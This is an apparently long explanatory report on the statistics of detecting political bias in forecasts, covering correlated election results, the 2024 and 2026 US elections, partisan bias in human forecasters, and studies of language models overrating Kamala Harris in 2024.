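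A vendor who wants to show that a model is unbiased has a harder task, because a small test will usually find no bias even if one exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in models' behaviour, handles a similar problem by setting "equivalence bounds" in advance. In a test of forecasts, the buyer and vendor could agree to tolerate a bias of up to 3 points, and require the whole 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie between −3 and +3. A perfectly unbiased model would need about 2,400 independent toss-ups to have an 80% chance of passing.

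### Why safe seats add little

A US House election has 435 races, but most are not close. In a race where the Democrat has a 98% chance, the standard deviation of the error is only 0.14, which makes a bias of a given size easier to spot. But a bias towards the Democrat can't be large there, because a forecast can overrate a 98% favourite by at most 2 points.

A lean that turns a 50% chance into 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The same multiplier raises a 98% favourite's chance to only 98.36%. Detecting that increase would take about 12,000 such races, roughly 15 times as many as with toss-ups.

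Safe seats also lower the average error. If a model overrates the left by 5 points in 60 toss-ups and by 0.36 points in 375 safe seats, its mean error over all 435 races is 1 point. The evaluator should therefore report the close races separately and pick them using ratings or prices from before the election. Picking the races that turned out to be close would bring back the problem of grouping forecasts by their results.

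### Asking again doesn't add events

Asking a model about the same race many times adds little precision, because the race has only one result. Suppose a model's answers vary by about 10 points from one attempt to the next, and an evaluator asks about 100 toss-up races. With one answer per race, the standard error of the mean is 5.1 points. With ten answers per race, it falls only to 5.0, because nearly all the random variation comes from the results of the races. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent events would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points, about a third of the correct figure.

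This mistake is common in tests of language models. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for such tests and warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, repeats the warning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

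The same applies to rewording a question or using mirrored questions, which ask for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite, because every version is about the same event. Adding more models doesn't help either. If five similar chatbots give the Republican a 40% chance in a race and the Republican wins, the five errors all come from one result. Testing more models can show whether a lean is widespread, but the evidence that any of them is wrong still comes from the same set of results.

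### Correlated results

Races in the same election also often surprise forecasters in the same direction. If polls everywhere overstate support for Democrats by 3 points, a forecaster who relies on them will overrate Democrats in nearly every close race. Even if this affects 60 forecasts, it counts as one mistake.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation, *r*, the luck in *n* races cancels out more slowly than it would if they were independent. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent events that would carry as much information, is:

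*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the 435 House races have an effective sample size of 435 / (1 + 434 × 0.2) = 4.95, or about five independent races. Even if they were all toss-ups, an evaluator could reliably detect only a bias of about 63 points or more. More races would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, derived an equivalent formula for the share of races a forecaster calls correctly. It splits the variance of that share into two parts. For *n* races in each of *T* elections, where *v* is the variance for a single race, the total is:

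*v*(1 − *r*) / (*nT*) + *vr* / *T*

Adding races shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged. Only more elections can reduce the second part.

### What the correlation has to measure

The correlation in these formulas is between forecast errors, not between results. Errors are positively correlated when a party that beats its forecast in one district is more likely to beat its forecast in another. Democrats win Boston and Seattle in the same years, but everyone expects them to, so these wins create no shared error.

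Tan and Xiao (2026), in *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections*, estimated something close to this from betting prices. Kalshi had a market for the winner of each House district and another for the total number of Democratic seats. The district prices alone don't show how far the results will move together. If the results were independent, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out across districts, and the total would be fairly predictable. Prices in the seat-count market implied much higher probabilities of unusually high and low totals than independence would, so its traders evidently expected the districts to move together.

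In Tan and Xiao's model, each district has an underlying score that combines its usual politics, a national swing and local luck, and the Democrat wins if the score is above zero. They looked for the size of national swing that best reconciled the two sets of prices. On July 30, 2026, that size implied a correlation of 0.058 between any two districts' scores. They repeated the calculation for 236 days. The median correlation was about 0.046 before late March and 0.043 from May 8 onwards, with a volatile period in between.

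These correlations are between the underlying scores, and the correlation between win-or-loss results is weaker. For two toss-up seats, a score correlation of 0.058 converts to *r* = (2/π) × arcsin(0.058), or about 0.037. The result is lower still for safer seats.

| Toss-up races in one election | Effective number if *r* = 0.037 | Effective number if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 19 | 4.7 |
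| 435 | 26 | 5.0 |

On this evidence, *r* = 0.2 is too high for a typical pair of districts. But even with the lower figure, 60 toss-ups would give only as much information as 19 independent ones, and the smallest bias an evaluator could reliably detect would be about 32 points.

Districts in the same part of the country may move together much more closely. When Tan and Xiao added separate swings for nine regions, the correlation between scores was 0.33 within a region and 0.01 across regions. The within-region figure converts to *r* = 0.21 for toss-ups. About 13% of district pairs are in the same region, so the average across all pairs is still around 0.035. A test that covered only Midwestern races would have a much higher correlation than one spread across the country.

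These estimates come from market prices, not from measured errors, and they depend on the statistical model. When Tan and Xiao let their model stretch the differences between districts, the national correlation doubled to 0.118. They also had to adjust both sets of prices to get the best fit. A language model may add other shared errors. For example, if it hasn't seen the last month's polls, its forecasts may all be wrong in the same direction, which would make *r* higher than the markets imply.

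### How many elections it takes to compare forecasters

Grimmer and colleagues tested how long it would take to identify the best forecaster. They simulated thousands of years of elections, treating a 2020 presidential forecast by the website FiveThirtyEight as the exact truth, and compared that forecast's Brier scores for individual states with those of rival forecasts. It took 14 elections, or 56 years, to reliably distinguish the 2020 forecast from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 one, and 22 elections to distinguish it from prices on PredictIt. It would take longer with real elections, because the simulation assumed that politics never changes.

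The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that there are too few elections to rank good forecasters, but thought Grimmer and colleagues had exaggerated the problem. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objected to parts of their analysis that counted only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and scoring only the winner misses the error when a predicted landslide turns into a narrow win. It also treats a 40-point victory the same as the result in Minnesota's 1st district, where a recount left the Democrat ahead by 317 votes out of more than 325,000, according to Commander's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026).

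An evaluator could therefore ask a language model for vote shares as well as probabilities. If the errors follow a bell curve, this would reduce the number of independent toss-ups needed to detect a 5-point lean from 784 to about 500, and would make safe seats as useful as close ones. But forecast errors would still be correlated across races in the same election. If margins in all 435 districts had Tan and Xiao's correlation of 0.058, they would provide only as much information as about 17 independent margins.

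### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms went very well for Democrats. By December 4 they had won 260 House seats, with two races still undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They also took the Senate, where Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska brought them to 56 seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

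All the leading forecasters had favoured Democrats to win the House. Their final odds ranged from 84% at Decision Desk HQ to 98% at Morris's own site, FiftyPlusOne (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*). They disagreed more about the Senate. The table shows each forecaster's Brier score for control of the Senate, calculated from the published odds, and the score it would have received if Republicans had won.

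| Forecaster | Chance given to Democrats | Actual score | Score if Republicans had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's site) | 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Polymarket | 76% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Kalshi | 75.5% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| *The Economist* | about 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecasters rank in order of the probability they gave to a Democratic win, so a Republican win would have reversed the ranking. Morris acknowledges this, explaining FiftyPlusOne's success by saying that "the higher number was the better one". The result also does little to show which of the top forecasters is best, because a Democratic win was only 82/76 = 1.08 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under Polymarket's.

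Comparing the forecasts every day makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi in both chambers on all 95 days from August 1 to the election. But the 95 victories in each chamber all depend on one result, because once Democrats had won, whichever forecaster had given them the higher chance on a given day automatically scored better for that day.

The two chambers' results weren't independent either. On August 3, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave Democrats an 86% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate (both are sums of rounded figures). If the results were independent, Democrats would have had an 8% chance of winning only the Senate. In the model, the chance was 2%, because Democrats also won the House in most simulations where they won the Senate. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.33, so the two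 results together provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

Forecasts of individual races show the same pattern. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared those predictions with Polymarket's prices for 16 Senate races on the day before the election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment published these scores before Alaska's race was decided and assumed that Peltola would win, which turned out to be correct.

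If the Republican had held Alaska, the scores would have been 0.108 and 0.130. One race could therefore have changed each score by more than the actual gap between them, which was 0.015 points.

The superforecasters gained much of their advantage by giving Democrats better odds in races that Democrats won:

| State (Democrats won all five) | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
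| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% |

In these five races, the superforecasters put Democrats' chances of winning an average of 7 points higher than Polymarket did. They may have known more about the candidates, or they may have had a small lean towards Democrats in a year when that happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Polymarket did better in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska, but 16 races on one night aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

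A shared surprise can distort signed errors just as much. In August, FiftyPlusOne's median forecast was 230 Democratic House seats, with a range of 211 to 253. Democrats won at least 260, so the forecast underrated them by an average of about 7 percentage points of win probability per district (30/435). If all the uncertainty had come from 60 independent toss-ups, a miss this large would be nearly eight standard deviations from the forecast and would look like overwhelming evidence of bias against Democrats. Yet by November the same site was giving Democrats a better chance of winning the House than any other forecaster Morris tracked. A larger national swing than expected explains the error without any political bias.

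### The 2024 and 2016 elections

Forecasters who leaned toward Trump scored better on the 2024 presidential election. Crane and Strumpf report that markets gave Trump a chance 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did through that autumn. After he won, four markets without tight betting limits had lower, and so better, average Brier scores for the national race (0.166 to 0.185) than three poll-based models (0.241 to 0.252).

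Nearly all of this gap comes from the markets' higher odds on the winner. A forecaster who gave Trump 57% every day would have scored 0.43² = 0.185, and one who gave 59.5% would have scored 0.164. If Harris had won, they would have scored 0.325 and 0.354, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi beat the models in each of the seven battleground states. But Trump won all seven, so these results largely reflect the same surprise. In 24 House races that had attracted little betting, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better).

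Markets were less favourable to Democrats than Silver Bulletin's model in both 2024 and 2026. Someone might conclude from 2024 alone that the model underrated Republicans, or from 2026 alone that the markets underrated Democrats, but one election is too little evidence for either conclusion. The study of election betting from 1880 to 2025, which found no lean in prices, is better evidence on the markets because it covers many elections.

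A single election can still discredit an extreme forecast. On the morning of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance, *The New York Times* 91%, *The Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Trump's victory was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's. Gelman therefore thinks the data can rule out 99% forecasts. But this is better evidence of overconfidence than of political bias, since a forecaster who gives every favourite 99% will eventually be wrong about favourites from both parties.

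A small lean is much harder to detect. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives the left a 50% chance in each of 60 toss-up races, and another gives it 55%. The biased forecaster will get the better Brier score whenever the left wins more than 52.5% of the races. With *r* = 0.037, this happens in about two elections out of five. If the left wins 60% of the races, the biased forecaster scores 0.2425 and the unbiased one 0.25.

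### Calculating honest error bars

The simplest way to allow for correlation is to group questions by the event that links them and treat each group as one observation. For elections, the evaluator can calculate the mean signed error for each election and see how much those means vary.

Suppose a model's mean errors in five elections, each with 100 toss-ups, are +16, −7, +12, −2 and +6 points. The overall mean is +5. Treating the 500 races as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero and appears to show a lean to the left. Treating the five elections as the observations gives an interval of about −7 to +17, which is consistent with no bias or with a lean in either direction.

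The second interval is wider partly because it is based on only five observations. With only one election, the evaluator can't calculate an interval this way, because there is no measure of how much the model's mean error varies between elections. Any error bar then has to rely on an estimate of *r* from elsewhere, such as past elections or betting markets.

Other questions need grouping too. Forecasts of how long a government shutdown will last, whether federal workers will miss a payday and whether the president's approval will fall may all depend on the same negotiations. Bets on whether several Ukrainian towns will be captured may depend on one offensive. The evaluator should assign the groups before the results are known, for the same reason that sides should be coded in advance.

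### Finding more independent events

Covering more elections makes bias easier to detect, but it takes many of them. If each election supplies 60 toss-ups with *r* = 0.037, it takes 11 elections to detect a 10-point bias and 42 to detect a 5-point bias. At one election every two years, 42 would take more than 80 years, and developers replace their models long before then.

Elections in other countries can supply more results while a model is still in use. These results aren't fully independent, because something like a rise in world food prices can hurt governments in many countries. But if some of those governments are on the left and others on the right, a general swing against incumbents will partly cancel out. The main drawback is that a model might overrate the left in the US but not in Japan, so evaluators should also report results by country. If the claim is about American politics,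 a large international sample wouldn't make up for having only one American election.

Questions about court rulings, bills, appointments and economic figures can add more independent events than another hundred races on the same night. Suppose an evaluator has 50 unrelated news events with four questions each, and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3. Each group counts as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 2.1 independent questions, so the 200 questions count as about 105. In one election with *r* = 0.037, 200 toss-ups count as only about 24. However, questions about news events are harder to code by political side, and many won't be close.

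### Using reference forecasts

The gap between a model's forecast and a market price or a human crowd's estimate doesn't depend on who wins, so a national surprise can't affect it. If the gap has a standard deviation of about 10 points across questions, the evaluator needs 32 independent questions to detect an average gap of 5 points, since (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.05)² = 31.4. Detecting an average gap of 2 points takes 196 questions, compared with 4,900 when forecasts are compared with outcomes.

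Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for language model tests in general. However, the gaps between the model and the market can be correlated too. If the market reacts to a new poll before the model does, the model may differ from the market in the same direction in every race. The evaluator should therefore still group the questions and spread the comparison over several dates and topics.

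Good Judgment could have measured how far the superforecasters' forecasts were from Polymarket's, on average, before anyone voted. But it would have needed the results of many more elections to tell whether the gap came from better information or a lean towards Democrats.

### Publishing the plan first

An evaluator can also reduce the risk of being misled by luck by registering a date-stamped plan before the results come in. The plan should fix the questions, side coding, main measure, groups, forecast dates, smallest bias that would matter and sample size needed to detect it. It should also list every model and topic the evaluator will test. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find a bias when none exists. *evalci* therefore corrects for all the comparisons between models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

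If a developer trains the model on some of the questions, the plan should also put each group of related questions entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that questions from the same period can reveal each other's answers. For example, training a model on who won an election also gives it information about who won the primaries.

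Reviews of the 2026 midterms show how much the results depend on choices that a plan would settle. Good Judgment compared last-day forecasts for 16 Senate races and found that its superforecasters had beaten Polymarket. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared forecasts for House races and found that Polymarket had beaten Silver Bulletin's model, but warned that this was only one contest. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), *The New York Times* looked at the whole campaign and found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of it but improved as the election approached.

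Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepts that markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days, but argues that accuracy earlier in the campaign matters more. Good Judgment and FiftyPlusOne both sell forecasts, so they have a commercial interest in which comparison readers trust. These findings can all be true, and someone who chose the races and dates after the election could have supported almost any ranking.

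## Do people's forecasts reveal their politics?

A forecasting test can find political bias only if politics affects forecasts. Leonid's method, for example, assumes that part of every forecaster's error comes from a personal bias. Researchers can check the effect of politics in people by asking them which side they support. A party's supporters rate its chances higher than its opponents do. The difference is large among ordinary voters and smaller among professional economists. Paying people for accuracy usually narrows partisan gaps, but studies disagree about how much.

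### Voters expect their own candidate to win

University of Michigan surveys have long asked Americans whom they plan to vote for and who they think will win. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, list the answers for the 12 presidential elections from 1952 to 1996. Each time, between 71% and 84% of voters expected the candidate they preferred to win. Six of the elections show how much the pattern varies:

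| Election | Democratic voters who expected the Democrat to win | Republican voters who expected the Republican to win | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 78% | 84% | 63 points |
| 1980 | 87% | 80% | 67 points |
| 1984 | 29% | 99% | 28 points |
| 1988 | 52% | 94% | 46 points |
| 1992 | 88% | 69% | 57 points |
| 1996 | 99% | 26% | 25 points |

The gap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so it would be zero if both groups had the same expectations. It was smallest in 1984 and 1996, when one candidate had a clear lead in the polls, which made wishful thinking harder.

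These gaps exaggerate the disagreement because the surveys made people name a winner. A forced choice can make small differences look large, as in Convovo's test of chatbots. Probabilities are more informative. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues (2012) asked more than 19,000 people for the chance that each candidate would win particular states. Partisans gave their own candidate higher chances, though education and skill with numbers reduced the bias. The errors largely cancelled out in the group's average forecast, which was more accurate than both FiveThirtyEight and the prediction market Intrade.

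*Wishful Thinking and Social Influence in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, a related paper on the same survey, reports that Republicans were worse forecasters overall. But Obama won comfortably, so this may only mean that Republicans leaned towards the losing side.

### Does the preference cause the forecast?

People may expect their candidate to win because they want that outcome. But they may also come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, or they may know many people who vote the same way. Uhlaner and Grofman considered this last explanation for people's expectations about the 1980 election in *The Race May Be Close But My Horse Is Going to Win*. A Carter supporter whose friends all supported Carter had real evidence that he was popular, but from an unrepresentative sample.

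In *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010) questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the election to test whether preferences predicted later changes in expectations, or the reverse. They found that preferences shaped expectations, but not the other way round. This is good evidence against the idea that people just back the likely winner, but weaker evidence against the influence of friends, because someone who starts to like a candidate may also start spending more time with that candidate's supporters.

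Better information doesn't always reduce wishful thinking. In *Attempts to Debias Wishful Thinking in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, participants who saw current polls or experts' opinions before predicting the winner showed as much wishful thinking as those who saw neither.

### Partisans who bet their own money

Unlike survey respondents, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a University of Iowa research project, risk their own money on their forecasts. In its 1988 presidential market, each contract paid one dollar multiplied by a candidate's share of the vote. On each active day, Bush's supporters bought an average of 1.12 net Bush contracts and sold 2.26 net Dukakis contracts, while Dukakis's supporters bought 2.01 net Dukakis contracts and sold 1.59 net Bush contracts.

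The traders also disagreed about who won the candidates' debates. After the last one, 78% of Bush's supporters thought Bush had won, compared with 20% of Dukakis's supporters. Traders acted on such opinions. In the two days after the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised Bush's share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, while those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4 points.

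Forsythe and colleagues found a similar pattern in a market on the 1993 Canadian election. Supporters of the New Democratic Party had 17% of their investments in its contracts, compared with 5% for all traders. These figures show the direction of the bias but not how much it shifted traders' probability estimates, because a trader who thinks a contract is slightly underpriced may buy one or a hundred.

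Despite these biases, the 1988 market predicted the result better than the polls. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) attributes this to a small group of unbiased traders who set the prices. Of the 192 traders, 22 regularly made offers close to the market price, and the paper found no significant political bias among them.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Among these 22 traders, the two candidates' supporters still differed by about 2.5 Dukakis contracts a day, compared with 3 among the other traders. The 2.5-contract gap wasn't statistically significant because the estimate for such a small group was imprecise. On Bush contracts, though, the gap was much smaller than among the other traders.

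Opposing biases may also have cancelled out, as they did in the 2008 survey. Forsythe and colleagues tested the effect of a shared preference in a laboratory experiment. Participants traded blue and green certificates. Only one colour would pay 1,000 units of play money, and everyone knew that blue had a 30% chance and green 70%. In some rounds, every trader would also get a $2 prize if a particular colour came up. The prize did not change the odds, but that colour's average price rose in nine of ten cases, typically by 85 units, or 8.5% of the payout. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one session and its prices were too high in general.

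### Political experts and economists

The best-known study of expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did little better than someone who gave all three answers equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

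Experts on the left and right were about equally accurate, and their style of thinking mattered more than their politics. Tetlock called people who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily "foxes". Foxes made better forecasts, and the worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range predictions about their own speciality.

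Accuracy scores don't show the direction of errors, so they can't rule out that ideology affected the experts' forecasts. Tetlock gives an example from the 1980s of how ideology can mislead both sides. Conservatives expected the Soviet system to remain rigid, while liberals expected President Reagan's hard line to strengthen the hardliners in Moscow. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards both used their existing theories to explain them.

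Economists' forecasts provide better evidence about the direction of experts' errors. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, matched participants in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. When a Republican was president, Republican economists predicted economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did. The Republicans were also less accurate in those years, so their optimism doesn't seem to have come from better information.

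Lakdawala has written that the two groups made almost identical growth forecasts under Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden. Their forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates did not differ consistently under presidents of either party. According to the paper, economists rely more on their prior beliefs, including political ones, when forecasting growth because it is harder to predict. Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news, which suggests that they sincerely expected tax cuts to help.

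An evaluator who tested these economists only on inflation, or only under Democratic presidents, would have found no bias.

### Paying people for correct answers

People may give partisan survey answers that they don't believe. Someone who dislikes the president might say that unemployment is rising just to express disapproval. Researchers have tested this by paying a random group of participants for correct answers.

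Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans five questions about the economy in 2004 and five in 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They counted an error as "congenial" if it suited the respondent's party, and measured bias by subtracting the percentage of uncongenial errors from the percentage of congenial ones. Like the signed error, this measure shows the direction of people's mistakes. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. Paying one or two dollars for each correct answer reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

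In the 2008 survey, some participants got no money but saw a message asking them to be as accurate as possible. The message reduced bias about as much as payment did. The bias was 3.4 points with the message, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to halve the effect of both the message and payment, although that difference could have been due to chance.

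Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found an even larger effect. Paying for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, and adding a smaller payment for "don't know" cut it by about 80%. Many people who give a partisan answer apparently know they are guessing.

### Insincere answers or real beliefs?

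Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap between partisans' factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real". In this view, people know the uncomfortable answer, or know that they don't know the answer, but give the partisan one because doing so has no consequences for them. Some people clearly do this. In one experiment, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. About 15% of Republicans said the visibly smaller Trump crowd was the larger one, compared with 4% of Democrats.

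But payment can also change sincere answers by making people think harder. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might guess that it is high because a Republican is president. With money at stake, the same person may look for better evidence. In Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey, the offer of payment at least got people's attention. The typical participant spent 30 seconds on the introductory screen if it offered payment and 9 seconds if it didn't.

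Several later studies suggest that many partisan beliefs are sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) found little evidence that people who said Trump had won the 2020 election were insincere, though only about half of them were confident that he had. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, report that paying people for accuracy did not remove partisan bias in their judgments of claims they had never seen before. Forecasts are more like these unfamiliar claims than like quiz questions, because nobody can know the answer yet.

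The review *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) adds that a belief people drop when holding it hurts them may never have mattered much to them. They may have used it to justify a loyalty they keep either way, much as the commenter on Leonid's post suggested.

### New experiments with economic forecasts

Two recent experiments paid people for forecasts instead of facts, and got very different results.

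In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year. They ran the survey in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in March 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Some participants received a fixed fee, while others could earn up to $10 a year later, depending on how close their forecast was. Each party's supporters expected higher inflation when the other party held the presidency, but this gap was much smaller among participants who were paid for accuracy.

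*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes the other experiment, which the political scientist Matthew Graham ran in April and May 2025. More than 2,800 people predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet published. A $2 bonus for a correct answer made people spend longer on the questions but barely changed the partisan gap.

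Graham also reanalysed 44 US studies of insincere survey answers, some of which used methods other than payment. According to PoliSciData, the 2026 paper concludes that insincerity alone doesn't explain most partisan gaps.

| Evidence | Gap without an incentive | Gap with an incentive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, economic facts | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | 47% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, inflation forecasts in March 2025 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 66% |
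| Graham's experiment, economic forecasts in spring 2025 | 0.44 standard deviations | 0.38 standard deviations | 14% |
| Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies, all methods | 19% of the answer scale | 14% of the answer scale | About 25% |

The units differ, so only the last column is comparable, and even those figures depend on how researchers measure the gap. Rholes and Wabitsch compared the parties' whole distributions of answers, which gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight. In March 2025, Democrats who weren't paid for accuracy predicted average inflation of 14.9%, but their median forecast was only 5%. Payment reduced the difference between the two parties' medians by 38%, from 3.2 points to 2.0. It may therefore have discouraged extreme answers more than it changed ordinary partisan expectations.

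### What carries over to language models

These studies are direct evidence that people's politics can affect their forecasts, even when they are professionals or have money at stake. The studies apply to language models only by analogy. A model doesn't benefit when a party wins, and nobody pays it for a correct answer, so there's no good reason to assume that it engages in wishful thinking.

Uhlaner and Grofman's explanation based on friends is a closer parallel to a model, because it doesn't involve wishful thinking. A voter can overrate a candidate's chances after hearing mostly from that candidate's supporters, and a model might do the same after training on text that came mostly from one side. Most people who wrote predictions online weren't paid for accuracy, so they may not have believed what they wrote. That doesn't matter much in this case, because a model learns from the text either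 way.

The resulting lean could still be small. For example, Democrats might give their side a 60% chance in toss-up races, while Republicans give Democrats 40%. A model that simply averaged these predictions would give Democrats 50% if each party had written half of them, and 54% if Democrats had written 70%. An evaluator would need about 1,200 independent toss-up races to reliably detect that 4-point lean. Real models also learn from polls and past results, which could make the lean even smaller.

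The effect of asking people to be accurate suggests an inexpensive experiment with models. An evaluator could ask a model for the same forecasts with and without a statement that they will be scored against the results. If the statement reduced a partisan lean, the ordinary answers would be a poor guide to the model's best estimates. But a reduction wouldn't show that the ordinary answers were insincere, because the statement might just prompt the model to imitate more careful writers.

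## What models predicted about elections, and what happened

Language models' predictions about the 2024 US presidential election were often too favourable to Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Researchers found this by asking models to predict poll answers and state vote shares, and to answer as individual voters. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because it covers only one election, some models refused to answer, and small changes in wording could reverse the result. Earlier elections don't provide much more evidence, because the models' training data includes the results.

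### Predicting the candidates' popularity

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and 22 variations of the prompt, some of which added a detail about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used some of these answers to compare predictions from nine model set-ups with five polls that Ipsos, ABC News/Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN conducted between July and October. The models had to predict how voters in an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, would answer when asked whether their opinion of Harris was favourable or unfavourable. They also had to predict answers to the same question about Donald Trump.

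| | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the models' errors | Too favourable compared with all five polls | Too favourable compared with three polls, not favourable enough compared with two |
| Typical size | Median prediction of about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls | 5 to 10 points |
| Difference between the highest and lowest model | More than 20 points | About 10 points |

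GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were the furthest off, with average predictions for Harris above 80%, while the polls showed voters almost evenly split. Some individual answers were much lower, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction on September 23 that 42% of voters would have a favourable opinion of Harris.

The results for Trump depended on the pollster. ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both interviewed people from August 23 to 27, but the models overrated Trump's popularity compared with ABC's poll and underrated it compared with Quinnipiac's.

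Giving models internet access didn't consistently reduce the errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cen and colleagues limited answer length to save money, and many answers from the internet versions were cut off. Some models' forecasts barely changed in response to the campaign, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout.

None of this directly measures whether a model's forecasts favor one side. A model could rate Harris as popular and still predict that Trump would win. The researchers also compared predictions about an exit poll with surveys taken before the election, three of which covered all adults, not just voters. That mismatch might explain a few points of error, but not an error of 30 points.

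### Why did the models overrate Harris?

Polling error could explain the Harris results only if all five polls had missed a large number of people who liked her. Parikh and colleagues point out that polls underestimated Trump's support in 2016 and 2020. If the 2024 polls had the same problem, they were probably too favourable to Harris, and the models' real errors were even larger. The Trump results are inconclusive because errors of 5 to 10 points are no larger than the differences between polls.

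The questions about the two candidates differed only in the name, and the models' predictions for Trump weren't consistently too high. This suggests that the models don't overrate every politician's popularity.

Another possibility is that the models knew less about Harris than about Trump, who had been at the centre of US politics for a decade. Harris became the likely nominee only in July 2024. This could explain why the models disagreed more about Harris, but not why all nine erred in the same direction.

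The direction of the bias could be explained by training data that came disproportionately from people who liked Harris. This would still be a directional bias, but it would reflect a mistaken picture of the public, not necessarily a preference for Harris in the model itself. Safety training could have a similar effect if it made models more likely to produce favourable statements about some candidates because those statements were treated as less risky. Parikh and colleagues suggest both explanations, but their data can't separate them. Comparing each chatbot with its base model, which hasn't had safety training, would help separate them.

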